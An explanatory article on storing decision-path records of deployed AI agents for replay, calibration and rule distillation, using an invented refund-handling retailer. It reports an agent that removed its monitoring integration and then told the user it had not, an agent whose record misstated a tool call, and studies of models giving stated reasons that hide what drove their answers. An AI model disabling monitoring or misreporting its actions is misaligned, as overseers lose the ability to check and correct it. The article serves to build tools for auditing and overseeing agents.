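# Using decision-path records for replay, calibration and rule distillation in deployed AI systems

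## What a decision-path record is and what it can be used for

A decision-path record is a stored account of one decision by a deployed AI system. It contains the inputs, the steps that followed, the tools the system called and what they returned, the action it proposed, the ruling on that proposal, the action taken and, once known, the outcome. Operators keep these records for auditing and tracing faults. They can also use them to test a new model on old cases, compare the system's judgements with the outcomes, and turn recurring patterns in its decisions into written rules.

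### Agents and execution paths

Most of the systems concerned are AI agents. An agent receives a task in ordinary language and carries it out through a series of actions not fixed in advance. It is built around a language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Ordinary software reads that text, carries out any instruction in it, such as looking up an order or sending a payment, and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next instruction. This loop repeats until the task ends.

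A hypothetical online retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a $240 coat arrived torn. The agent's model calls a lookup tool, which returns the order's price and delivery date. The model then proposes approving the refund. The retailer has a person review any refund above $200, so the proposal goes to a reviewer, who approves it, and a payment tool sends the money.

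*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls such a sequence an execution path. Formally, it is a finite list of steps, P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), each with a type, an input and an output. A step may be a call to a language model, whose output can vary from run to run; a call to a tool with a fixed format; or a delegation to another agent, which has its own path. The reviewer's approval also counts as a step. The builder chooses how finely to divide the path, and coarse steps hide detail. For example, if an agent writes a script and runs it as a single step, the record has only one entry for everything the script does.

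### Why the same task takes different paths

The agent may act differently when given the same request twice. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces the causes using a support agent much like the retailer's. At each point, the model assigns a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In the paper's toy calculation, four candidate tokens stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking the customer a question and denying the request, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Each token's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials, which gives 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. In about one run in five, the agent escalates the case instead of first looking up the order as it usually would, and it sees different information from then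 on.

Operators can turn off the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the top-scoring token, but runs can still differ. Databases change between runs and services time out. Commercial servers also process many customers' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can shift the arithmetic enough to swap two tokens with nearly equal scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that for one software-writing agent, temperature zero only delayed the median first difference between runs from the fifth token to the fifty-sixth.

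How much repeated runs of an agent differ depends on what is compared. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same call. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between runs was 0.87 for the order of the tools but only 0.69 for the arguments passed to them, and 60% of first differences arose in the first two steps. Variation in the arguments did not predict failure, but much of it was trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. A difference could matter more in a refund, where the argument may be the amount.

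Yagubyan tested older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, some as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on tasks that included simulated refunds. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it, and found that agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt.

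### The governing layer

Since nobody can inspect a path before it exists, operators put a governing layer between the model's proposed action and its execution. This layer is anything outside the model that can allow, block, change or escalate the action, such as a fixed rule, a filter, a second model or a human reviewer.

Kaptein and colleagues' paper, dated March 2026, describes in general terms how such a layer could work. Its building block is a policy, which is a function of the agent's identity A, the path so far P, the proposed next action s\*, and a store Σ of facts shared across the organisation's agents.

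π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The score represents the probability that carrying out s\* would violate the policy. The function is meant to be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can recompute the same score.

The retailer's $200 rule fits this form. Its policy returns 1 when s\* approves a refund above $200 and P contains no reviewer's approval, and 0 otherwise. For the torn coat, the policy returns 1 for the first proposal, so the software pauses. The reviewer's approval then enters the path as a new step, so the policy returns 0 for the same proposal and the refund goes through. An ordinary permission list cannot express this rule, because it checks only who is asking and for what type of action. An instruction in the model's prompt is weaker still, because it may make bad proposals rarer but cannot stop one.

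Where several policies apply, the framework combines their scores:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Depending on v, the layer passes the action, steers it (for instance, by adding a hint or asking for human approval) or blocks it. Scores of 0.3 and 0.2 combine to 0.44. The formula gives the probability that the action violates at least one policy only if the violations are independent, and violations of two rules about the same refund rarely are. The combined score also rises quickly as policies are added, so twenty policies that each return a seemingly harmless 0.05 produce a score of 0.64. The paper lists this build-up among its open problems.

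The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, as its authors state. It describes a commercial engine from Kyvvu, the company where two of the three authors work. The engine's scores express how serious a concern is, but no link between the scores and how often violations occur has been tested. According to Kyvvu's documentation, the engine by default takes the most severe score and does not use the product formula.

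Evidence that a governing layer helps has to come from elsewhere, and two simulation studies provide some. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) placed a second language model between a customer-service agent and its tools. The second model read the whole conversation and passed or blocked each call that would change data. On 50 simulated airline tasks, each run four times, this raised the share of tasks that GPT 5.4 got right every time from 46% to 58%. A simpler guard that checked only the call's arguments raised GPT 5.4's share to 52% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 72% to 58%, because it blocked too many legitimate changes. With only 50 tasks, some of the gains for single models could be noise, but the gain across all three models tested is statistically significant. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its governing layer intercepted 96.2%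 of unauthorised actions in a robot simulation. A governing layer can therefore change what an agent does, but it can also make wrong decisions.

### Proposed action, executed action and logging policy

Once a system has a governing layer, each decision involves a proposed action, which the model puts forward, and an executed action, which is what happens after the layer rules. The two are usually the same, but a reviewer may stop or reduce a refund. A ruling can also become invalid before it is carried out. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 on its own. It approves a claim at $4,800, but before the money is sent, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but no longer is, because the new estimate exceeds the agent's limit.

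Not every system keeps both actions. In PolicyGuard, a blocked call disappears from the stored conversation, while the simpler guard replaces it with an error message. Operators therefore have to choose early which fields to store.

So the model, its settings and the governing layer together produce a month of records. This combination is called the logging policy. "Policy" here means a complete way of deciding, whereas in Kaptein and colleagues' framework it means a single rule. The retailer would have a new logging policy if it changed the model, raised its threshold to $300 or hired stricter reviewers.

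### Three uses

Replay means running a recorded case again under a stated change and comparing the result with the record. The retailer could give last month's requests to a new model, supply the stored result of each lookup, and count the cases in which the model's proposal differs from the recorded one, without affecting customers or moving any money. Vispute and Kadam (2026) describe this procedure in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* for an agent that diagnoses database failures, comparing the two runs step by step and then the final diagnoses. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that reproducing an agent's failure requires at least a log of the random elements in the run, and that current testing frameworks give limited support for this.

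Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the agent attaches a 10% chance of fraud to each of 300 refunds, about 30 should turn out fraudulent. If 60 do, the agent underestimates the risk of fraud, and its operators can correct for that. The same check works on human reviewers who state how sure they are. Vispute and Kadam similarly ask how often a human expert disagrees with the agent's verdict when the agent reports confidence below 0.7. Answering that takes many records, each with the expert's judgement or the eventual outcome attached.

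Rule distillation turns regularities in past decisions into explicit rules that people can read, test and enforce. If the retailer's reviewers nearly always stop refunds to a card other than the one used to pay, someone can write that down as a rule and program it, so that reviewers no longer have to handle those cases. Kaptein and colleagues expect that most policies organisations need will be simple yes-or-no checks on the path, which take little computation and are easy to audit. A distilled rule of that kind can go straight into the governing layer, but it will also repeat any mistake the reviewers made consistently.

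Vispute and Kadam propose a single record format for replay, calibration and their version of rule distillation, which is a search for recurring patterns of reasoning. They have a design, a preliminary deployment and a test plan, but empirical validation is still under way.

### Only the executed action has an outcome

All of these uses are limited by the fact that a record shows only the outcome of the action that was executed. In Kaptein and colleagues' notation, a completed step has a type, an input and an output, but a proposed action has only a type and an input, because the output doesn't exist until the action runs. If the governing layer blocks the action, there will never be an output for better logging to capture. The retailer, for example, learns that a refund was fraudulent some weeks after paying it, but never learns whether a refund it blocked would have been fraudulent.

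The gap would exist even without a governing layer, because the model itself picks one action out of several it might have taken. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports that this choice can determine whether a diagnosis is right. The experiment took simulated medical consultations, kept each one unchanged up to the final turn, and drew the diagnosis ten times from the same model. Depending on the model, between 17% and 34% of the consultations were ambiguous, meaning that more than a fifth of the draws were right and more than a fifth were wrong. The experimenters could grade all ten draws because the simulated patients had known illnesses, but a retailer that refuses a refund has no known correct answer to check its decision against.

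### A month of refund requests

The invented retailer's agent handles 10,000 refund requests in a month. It proposes approval for 8,000 and refuses 2,000. Of the proposed approvals, 1,000 are for more than $200 and go to reviewers, who stop 400 of them. The retailer pays the remaining 7,600 refunds.

| What happened to the request | Requests | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent approved, $200 or less, paid without review | 7,000 | 140 |
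| Agent approved, above $200, reviewers let it through, paid | 600 | 12 |
| Agent approved, above $200, reviewers stopped it | 400 | no outcome in the record |
| Agent refused | 2,000 | no outcome in the record |

Of the 400 requests that the reviewers stopped, 100 would have been fraudulent. We know this only because the example is invented. The retailer did not pay those refunds, so its records contain no outcomes for them.

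## What to record so that a decision can be used later

Business software already logs who did what and when. TechTarget, a trade publication, calls this an audit trail and distinguishes it from a decision trail, which also records the evidence available at the time, how the AI system interpreted it, and what the human reviewer saw before ruling. An audit trail would be enough to prove that the retailer paid 7,600 refunds. Replay, calibration and rule distillation need more information, and operators have to store most of it when the decision is made because they cannot recover it later.

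### The fields and the uses that depend on them

Every record needs the exact versions of the model, the prompt, the tools and the governing layer's rules. Suppose the retailer raises its review threshold from $200 to $300 halfway through the month and nobody logs the change. A $250 refund would go to a reviewer in the first half of the month and straight to payment in the second, so anyone distilling rules from the month's records would find no consistent threshold. A fraud rate calculated for calibration would average over two logging policies. Without the prompt version, nobody replaying a case could tell whether a different result came from the new model or from an edit to the prompt.

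Many agents also search a document store and add the passages they find to the model's input. The record should include those passages as they stood at the time. If the returns period has since been cut from 30 days to 14, a new model that replays old cases under the current policy will refuse refunds that the old model rightly approved, and the refusals will look like the new model's mistakes. Vispute and Kadam store the identifiers of the passages that entered the model's input, rather than a list of everything the agent could have searched. Identifiers are enough only if the document store keeps old versions.

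The record should include the full arguments and results of every tool call. Replay fails without the results, because the new model would have nothing to read when it looked up an order. The operator can't call the tool again, since a new lookup would show the order as already refunded. The arguments matter more for distilling rules. For example, a refund to a card other than the one used to pay shows up only in the arguments to the payment tool.

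The record should keep both the proposed action and the executed one. Otherwise, the 400 refunds that the retailer's reviewers stopped and the 2,000 that the agent refused would all appear as unpaid, and the agent would seem to have refused 2,400. If the retailer then replayed the month with the same model, and the model repeated every proposal, the comparison would still show 400 disagreements in 10,000 cases, or 4%, all for refunds above $200. Anyone using that figure to judge a new model would mistake the reviewers' decisions for a change in the model's behaviour.

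The record should include the governing layer's verdict and the reason for it, alongside the two actions. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format to the Internet Engineering Task Force, with codes for denied and escalated actions and an optional field for human overrides. That field holds a pseudonym for the reviewer, a free-text reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. Rule distillation depends on the reason, because 400 refusals recorded without one would not show which were for a mismatched card and which were for a missing photograph. The record should also include what the reviewer had on screen. If a reviewer read only the agent's summaries of complaints, checking that reviewer's verdicts against outcomes would partly measure how good the summaries were.

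Off-policy evaluation relies on the propensity, which is the probability with which the whole logging policy took the action it took. This differs from the model's probability for a single token, such as the 0.637 in Hydari and Iqbal's example, because a refund takes many tokens and then has to pass the governing layer. The propensity is easiest to know when the operator randomizes deliberately. If the retailer paid a random 5% of the refunds its reviewers wanted to stop, its software could record 0.05 for each refund it released and 0.95 for each one it held back. If a system always decides the same way on the same input, the propensity is 1.

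The last field is a key, such as a refund number, that will also appear in the record of the later outcome. Calibration fails without this key, and the failure can go unnoticed. Of the retailer's 7,600 paid refunds, 152 (2%) turned out to be fraudulent. If a quarter of the fraud reports give only a customer's name and can't be matched to a refund, the records will show 114 frauds (1.5%), and an agent that correctly estimated the risk at 2% will look too cautious. The outcome field also needs a "not yet known" value, because a refund paid yesterday may still be reported as fraudulent.

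### The Agent Execution Record

Vispute and Kadam's proposed format, the Agent Execution Record, covers the first few of these fields and adds the agent's reasons. Their example starts with a ticket about clients that cannot connect to a database running on several machines, or nodes. The record opens with a file called the envelope, which holds the ticket, the versions of the agent, model and prompt, the retrieved passages, and the chain of people and systems on whose authority the agent acts. The agent then writes a plan to check that the database's name resolves to network addresses, check the listeners (the programs that accept connections on each node), check the network, and review recent changes.

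Every step has three reasoning fields next to the tool call. The intent is why the agent chose the action, the observation is what it concluded from the result, and the inference is how that conclusion changes its strategy.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Check the name lookup, to rule out a network cause | Check the listener on every node, to find the failing one |
| Tool result | The name resolves to three addresses | Nodes 1 and 2 are fine; node 3 has no listener |
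| Observation | Name lookup is healthy and all three addresses are responding | Node 3's listener is down, which explains the failures |
| Inference | Rule out name lookup and move to the listeners | Immediate cause found, but not the root cause; make a new plan |

A second version of the plan then replaces the first and cites step 2 as the reason for the change. In steps 3 and 4 the agent examines node 3's cluster software and system logs and concludes that the node ran out of memory. The final verdict includes an evidence chain of steps 2, 3 and 4, omitting step 1 because it contributed nothing to the diagnosis. It also lists the rejected alternatives, a misconfigured name and a broken network, each with the step that ruled it out.

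Both rejections cite step 1, but one of them is unjustified. A name lookup returns addresses without contacting them, so it cannot show that the addresses are responding or that the network is intact. The network check in the original plan never ran. A reader can catch this error only because the format keeps the tool's raw output beside the agent's observation, which is a good reason to store both.

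The files in the example have no field for a governing layer's ruling, a propensity or a later outcome. The retailer would have to record these using the domain-specific extensions that the format allows.

### Why saved state is not enough

Many agent frameworks already save a snapshot after every step so that a crashed run can resume. Vispute and Kadam write the snapshot at step k as Sₖ = (Mₖ, Cₖ, Tₖ), where M is the message history, C the framework's internal variables and T the tool calls with their results. They write the reasons as Rₖ = (Iₖ, Oₖ, Nₖ, Pₖ), where I is the intent, O the observation, N the inference and P the version of the plan in use. They claim that nobody can in general rebuild R from S both faithfully and in a form that allows comparison across runs, even though S includes every word the model produced.

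They argue this with the database case. Two runs might both check the listeners at step 2, one because the agent is working through the infrastructure from top to bottom, the other because it has spotted a telltale error code. The tool calls and results are identical, but the intents differ. The model may not have written down its intent, or may have made up the stated intent afterwards. Similarly, the saved output contains "no listener" but not what the agent took that to mean. Remarks about strategy vary with the model and the prompt, so a program extracting them from 1,000 runs would return uneven results.

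The argument shows that extraction is likely to be unreliable, but the paper doesn't measure how unreliable. Part of the argument also applies to the paper's own format, because a model that can invent a reason in its ordinary text can also invent one in a field labelled "intent". Recording reasons at the time makes them complete and uniform, which helps when comparing thousands of runs, but it doesn't make them true.

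Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the agent fills in these fields itself. They warn that it may compose explanations after the fact or write plausible but empty entries, and that style may differ between model families. They defend the practice by comparing it to doctors' case notes, which are also self-reported and still useful. Adding the fields to a running system also requires a new prompt, which creates a new logging policy, so records from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

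### Checking the agent's account of its actions

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that removed a monitoring integration and then told the user it had not. An operator therefore needs something other than the agent to log the agent's actions.

Vispute and Kadam propose capturing the agent's actions at three places outside its control. A wrapper around each tool server copies every request and response, a trap in the command shell logs every command, and a background process watches for changes to files. The agent can read these logs but cannot alter them. After the run, a script compares them with the agent's own record to find calls that the agent left out or invented, and tool names and arguments that don't match. In their deployment, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its call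 had gone to Ashburn. The script then gives the record a fidelity score from 0 to 1, which measures the record's accuracy and is unrelated to the fidelity of distilled rules.

The score covers only actions, so an agent with a perfect score could still give a false reason for a call. All three interceptors might also miss a tool that runs on the model provider's own servers. The planned evaluation includes average scores, types of mismatch, and expert ratings of the stated intent on 50 randomly chosen steps, but it has not yet been done. The retailer has a simpler check for refunds, its most important action, because its payment system keeps its own log of every one.

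### Whether stated reasons match what drove the decision

Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one of the answers. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint's influence. In a refund request, the hint might be a customer's remark that a colleague has already approved the payment.

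Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint's influence in between 39.7% and 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text, the working they produce before answering, but in only 28.6% of their answers. An operator with access to the thinking text should therefore store it and not rely on the explanation in the answer. The exact percentages are less reliable, because Young also found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

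Agents also raise the question of whether their actions match their stated decisions. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had three models play poker. When the models wrote their decision in a fixed tag, it differed from the action they took in less than 2% of cases. When a program instead inferred the decision from free text, the apparent mismatch rate was 22% to 26%, because a sentence such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger" names two moves. Operators can avoid that error by having the agent state its proposed action in a separate field.

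The link between the reasoning and the decision was weaker. Wang asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write down its estimates, restate the rule and then decide. In a third of the errors that could be classified, the estimates were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision contradicted them. In one hand, the rule was to raise if the chance of winning was above about 22%. The model estimated the chance at 42% but only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of 218 such errors, 99.5% were too cautious, so a rule distilled from Haiku's stated reasoning would have been bolder than the one it followed. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They made up only 8% of classifiable errors for DeepSeek-Reasoner, so the pattern varies by model.

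*Project Ariadne* (2026) intervened more directly by forcing an agent to start from a premise denying that humans are changing the climate. The agent still reached almost the same answer as before, with a similarity of 0.97. Ignoring a false premise is good for accuracy, but it means the written steps were not producing the answer.

Stated reasons still have some value. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, though far from perfect. According to the survey in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and can be "performative" when the model has already settled on one. If that carries over to refunds, the retailer would learn more from the reasons given in a tangled dispute than from those given for a routine $30 return.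 In either case, the retailer can treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it. If the agent says it refused a refund because the cards didn't match, the retailer can rerun the case with matching cards and see whether the agent still refuses.

### Whether a record answers the questions put to it

A long and well-formatted record can still lack a fact that an investigator needs. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) uses 64 synthetic cases to measure how often simple checks miss such gaps. The cases cover eight kinds of record, including the Agent Execution Record. Each kind appears once intact and seven times with damage, such as a missing policy or conflicting identities. The questions about each case include who acted, on whose authority, under which rule and with which versions, as well as what the agent requested and what the governing layer allowed or blocked.

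A check that accepted any case with a trace of the decision wrongly passed 48 of the 64 cases, or 75%. A check for a valid format also wrongly passed 75%, and a check for a signed or chained log wrongly passed 50%. These figures are a poor guide to real systems because 56 of the 64 cases were deficient by design, so a check that passed everything would have been wrong 87.5% of the time.

Two stricter checks, one requiring a full set of documents and the other applying a validator specific to each kind of record, made no such errors. Solozobov's scoring method, which judges each property separately, also passed no deficient case, but it classified only 56% of the properties correctly. Its accuracy was lowest, at 25%, on what the agent requested and what was allowed, blocked or executed. For the retailer, the lesson is to test its records with specific questions, such as which rule sent a given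 refund to a reviewer, before it needs the answers.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both duties cover only the logs under that party's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. A company that rents an agent from a vendor should therefore agree in its contract who holds the records.

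The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Sharif's draft, from March 2026, gives the old date of August 2026. It also places the six-month minimum in Article 12, but the minimum is in Articles 19 and 26. A refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act. Even for systems that are, Article 12 doesn't expressly require full tool results or propensities, so a log could satisfy the law and still be useless for replay.

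Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was drafted as *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Voting on that draft closed on 11 February 2026, and ISO/IEC then moved to a final draft. DIN, the German standards body, already refers to a 2026 edition and a final draft for adoption in Europe on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A separate European standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is tied to the AI Act. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and its publication is listed for 30 May 2027.

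### Privacy and retention

Keeping everything is unlikely to take too much storage. Vispute and Kadam estimate that the record of a ten-step investigation takes 25 to 130 kilobytes. If the record of each refund request took as much, the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests would fill at most 1.3 gigabytes. But those records would hold names, addresses, payment details and customers' photographs. European data protection law (the GDPR) requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it.

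Sharif's draft keeps raw inputs and outputs out of the audit log. The log holds a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. Each entry also includes a hash of the entry before it, which exposes later tampering. Operators who want to replay cases also need the raw data, because a new model needs the original text and can't work from hashes. The draft allows them to keep this data in a separate store with its own access controls, linked to the log by a record number.

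Hashing doesn't always hide the data. A refund of up to $1,000 has only 100,000 possible amounts, so anyone with its plain hash could find the amount by trying them all. Replacing personal details with stand-ins is another option, but each detail needs its own stand-in, used consistently. If every card number became the word "card", for example, reviewers could no longer see a pattern of refunds going to a different card.

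How long to keep a record depends on when its outcome arrives. By default, Vispute and Kadam's software keeps 50 records and deletes them after 14 days, unless someone marks them for keeping. The retailer handles about 330 requests a day, so new records would displace an old one in under four hours. Even 14 days would be too short, because reports of fraud arrive weeks after payment. The retailer could keep the full record until the outcome is known, then strip the personal details from most cases and keep a small, protected set for replay.

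Customers can also ask the operator to erase their data. In Sharif's format, the operator destroys the entry's content but leaves a "tombstone" with its number, time and original hash, so that the rest of the chain can still be checked. Erasure can distort the figures if some groups of customers request it more often than others. If 500 of the 2,000 customers whom the agent refused had their records erased, and nobody else did, the agent's approval rate would appear to be 84% when it was 80%. The tombstones would show that 500 records were missing, but not that they were all refusals.

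## Re-running recorded decisions with a new model

Before the retailer replaces the model behind its refund agent, it can replay last month's requests through the new model and see which decisions change. To interpret the changes, it needs to know what stayed the same between the two runs and how often the old model's decisions would have changed if it had been rerun on the same requests.

### Three ways to revisit a case

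In a read-through, a person or program reviews the stored record without running any model. This can show why the old agent approved a refund, but it gives no information about a new model.

In a mock replay, the new model runs and software answers its tool calls from the record. If the order lookup returned a price of $240 last month, the new model also receives $240. The replay shows what the new model would have proposed with the information the old one had.

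In a live rerun, the new model calls the real tools and gets current results. This tests the whole system as it works now, but if the decision differs, the cause could be the new model or data that have changed since the original run. A live rerun can also do harm by repeating real actions. ZenML warns in *Replay a failure and fork it*, a guide to its own replay software, that the default setting passes calls to live tools, so replaying a refund pays the customer again.

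Running the tools on a copy of the data avoids the second payment. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that re-runs business decisions in an isolated copy of a company's records. For each tool call, the system can reuse the recorded response, query the copy, or return a chosen result such as a timeout. In tests, all three methods agreed when nothing had changed. When a budget or a supplier's details had changed, the recorded response still gave the old value, while the copy gave the new one. Anyone reporting replay results should therefore state how the system answered the tool calls.

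### The procedure

The retailer first chooses which requests to re-run. ZenML's *Build a regression suite from production* suggests a recent sample of traffic plus cases from past incidents, frozen so that later tests use the same set. A random sample of 500 from the retailer's 10,000 requests would include only about 20 of the 400 that reviewers stopped. The retailer could add 100 more stopped requests, but it should report their results separately so they don't distort the overall share of decisions that change.

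The next step is to record what the re-run holds fixed. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) lists the input, the prompt, the tool definitions, the program that extracts the decision from the model's text, the rule for when to stop, and the state of the data. It also lists the sampling settings, both as intended and as sent, because the two can differ. In the paper's own study, the software was meant to set the temperature to zero, but its requests to Anthropic's models left the setting out while the logs recorded it as zero.

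Next, the retailer reruns the old model several times on the same cases. ZenML advises stopping if an unchanged replay does not reproduce the original, because the run must then depend on something the recording lacks. The cause could be a missing tool result or the model's ordinary variation, and a single rerun can't distinguish the two. The retailer has to do these reruns while the old model is still available and unchanged. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), who describes an open-source recorder for agents in *NovaFabric*, notes that the weights and routing of hosted models can change without notice.

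The retailer then runs the new model on the same cases, the same number of times, with nothing else changed. (It could instead keep the model and change one of the governing layer's rules.) Suppose the old model changes its proposal on 3% of cases when re-run, and the new model differs from the record on 4%. Most of the new model's differences could be ordinary variation. Comparing the runs case by case is more informative. If the old model approved a refund in all five reruns and the new one refused it in all five, the new model has probably changed that decision. If the old model approved it in only three of five, one refusal by the new model is weak evidence of a change.

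Finally, someone has to read the changed cases, because the new model may be right where it disagrees with the record. Of the 7,600 refunds the retailer paid, 152 were fraudulent. A new model that refused exactly those 152 and approved the rest would correctly disagree with the record on 2% of paid refunds.

### How much an unchanged agent varies

Khatchadourian's study gives an idea of how much the old model can vary between runs. It used a testing framework called the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH) to compare repeated runs of the same agent with the same model. The records cover 2,957 runs in 12 configurations, each pairing a particular model with one of two synthetic financial tasks. In one task, the agent examined alerts about suspicious transactions and chose to dismiss, investigate or escalate them. In the other, it handled faulty data by fixing the problem automatically,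 escalating it or quarantining the data. Each task had 50 cases, although two configurations covered fewer.

The main measure was unanimity, the share of cases in which every run agreed. It depends heavily on what counts as agreement. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4 on the faulty-data task, with three runs per case.

| What the comparison covers | A difference it could reveal in a refund case | Unanimous cases |
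|---|---|---|
| Final decision | One run approves and another refuses | 84% |
| Set of tools used | Only one run checks the courier's records | 56% |
| Tools in order, with repeats | One run looks up the order twice | 26% |
| Tools and arguments | The same lookup uses a different order number | not measured |
| Tools, arguments and results | The same lookup returns a different delivery date | not measured |

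Each comparison of tools is stricter than the one above it, so agreement can only stay the same or fall. Decisions don't fit into that ranking, because an agent can make the same calls and still decide differently. On the transaction alerts, GPT-OSS 20B used the same tool sequence in every run for 46 of the 50 cases, but reached the same decision in every run for only 43. In three cases, the decision changed while the sequence stayed the same, and an operator who checked only the path would have missed the change.

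Checking only the decision can miss equally important differences in which tools the model calls. In one of Claude Sonnet 4's cases, a trade had a negative price. The model quarantined it in all three runs but called the tool that escalates a case to a person in only one. A retailer would want to know if its new model had stopped notifying reviewers, even if its decisions looked the same.

### The number of runs and the choice of measure

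Unanimity also falls as the number of runs rises. Suppose an agent gives one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently each time. The chance that k runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight, although the agent is the same. In the study, models on hosted services had three runs per case and models on local machines had eight. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS 20B both scored 84% for decisions on the faulty-data task, but GPT-OSS did so over eight runs. If every case behaved like the two-label example, that score would imply a 98% chance of the usual label for GPT-OSS and only 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.

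A different measure can make the same records look much more consistent. In *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a follow-up study, Khatchadourian calculated the share of runs that gave the most common result for each case, then averaged it over cases. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on the faulty-data task was 95% for decisions and 67% for tool order, compared with 84% and 26% when all runs had to match. With three runs, the average share is always at least a third, while the rate of unanimous cases can be zero.

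The original study tested Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-OSS 20B, Granite 3.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, all of which are more than a year old. The follow-up tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026 and kept the arguments and results of their tool calls. Averaged over both tasks, the most common decision accounted for 95% and 94% of runs respectively, the most common tool order for 69% and 67%, and the most common full path for 52% and 45%. Claude Sonnet 4's tool-order figure in the original study was 73%. The settings differed, so the figures don't establish a trend, but there is no sign in them that newer models take more consistent paths.

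Some of the variation in tool arguments was only in wording, but some changed what the agent found. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated each time. In one run, it searched for earlier fixes with a slightly different term and found nothing. In the other two, it found an entry summarising 50 similar cases.

### How gaps in the logs limited the study

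The study's figures for decisions are less certain than they look, because the software filled in a default label when it could not find an allowed decision in the model's text. The default was the last label on the list, which was "investigate" for alerts and "quarantine" for faulty data, and the logs record it the same way as a real decision. This matters most for the 84% result, where Claude Sonnet 4's most common decision was "quarantine" in 49 of the 50 cases. Some of that agreement could reflect repeated failures to read the model's answer. A separate value for "no decision found" would have made those failures identifiable.

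The software also rewrote the logs of cases in which the decision had changed between runs, leaving their lists of tool results empty, so Khatchadourian could not check whether the evidence supported the agents' decisions. This erased the results mainly in the cases where they would have been most useful, since an investigator would first want to know whether the agents had received different information in each run.

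High agreement doesn't show that the records are complete, either. In the follow-up, Khatchadourian ran two small models 48 times and then deleted the first tool call or all tool calls from every record. The records still agreed perfectly because they all had the same gap. Comparing them with a separate log of completed calls revealed every deletion.

### When the new model asks for something new

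A mock replay can continue only while the record contains the information the new model requests. In the torn-coat case, the old agent looked up the order and proposed approving the refund. A replay with a new model might go as follows.

1. The new model reads the customer's message and looks up the order. The software finds the same call in the record and returns the stored price and delivery date.
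2. The new model asks the courier's system for the delivery photograph. The old model never fetched it, so the record contains no response. This is the divergence.
3. The new model might approve the refund if the photograph shows a damaged parcel and question the customer if it does not. The record can't settle which it would have done.

The retailer has still learned from the replay that the new model checks evidence the old one ignored. But some divergences are only differences in format, such as "#4417" instead of "4417". The retailer can remove these by converting arguments to a standard form, provided the conversion doesn't also remove differences that matter.

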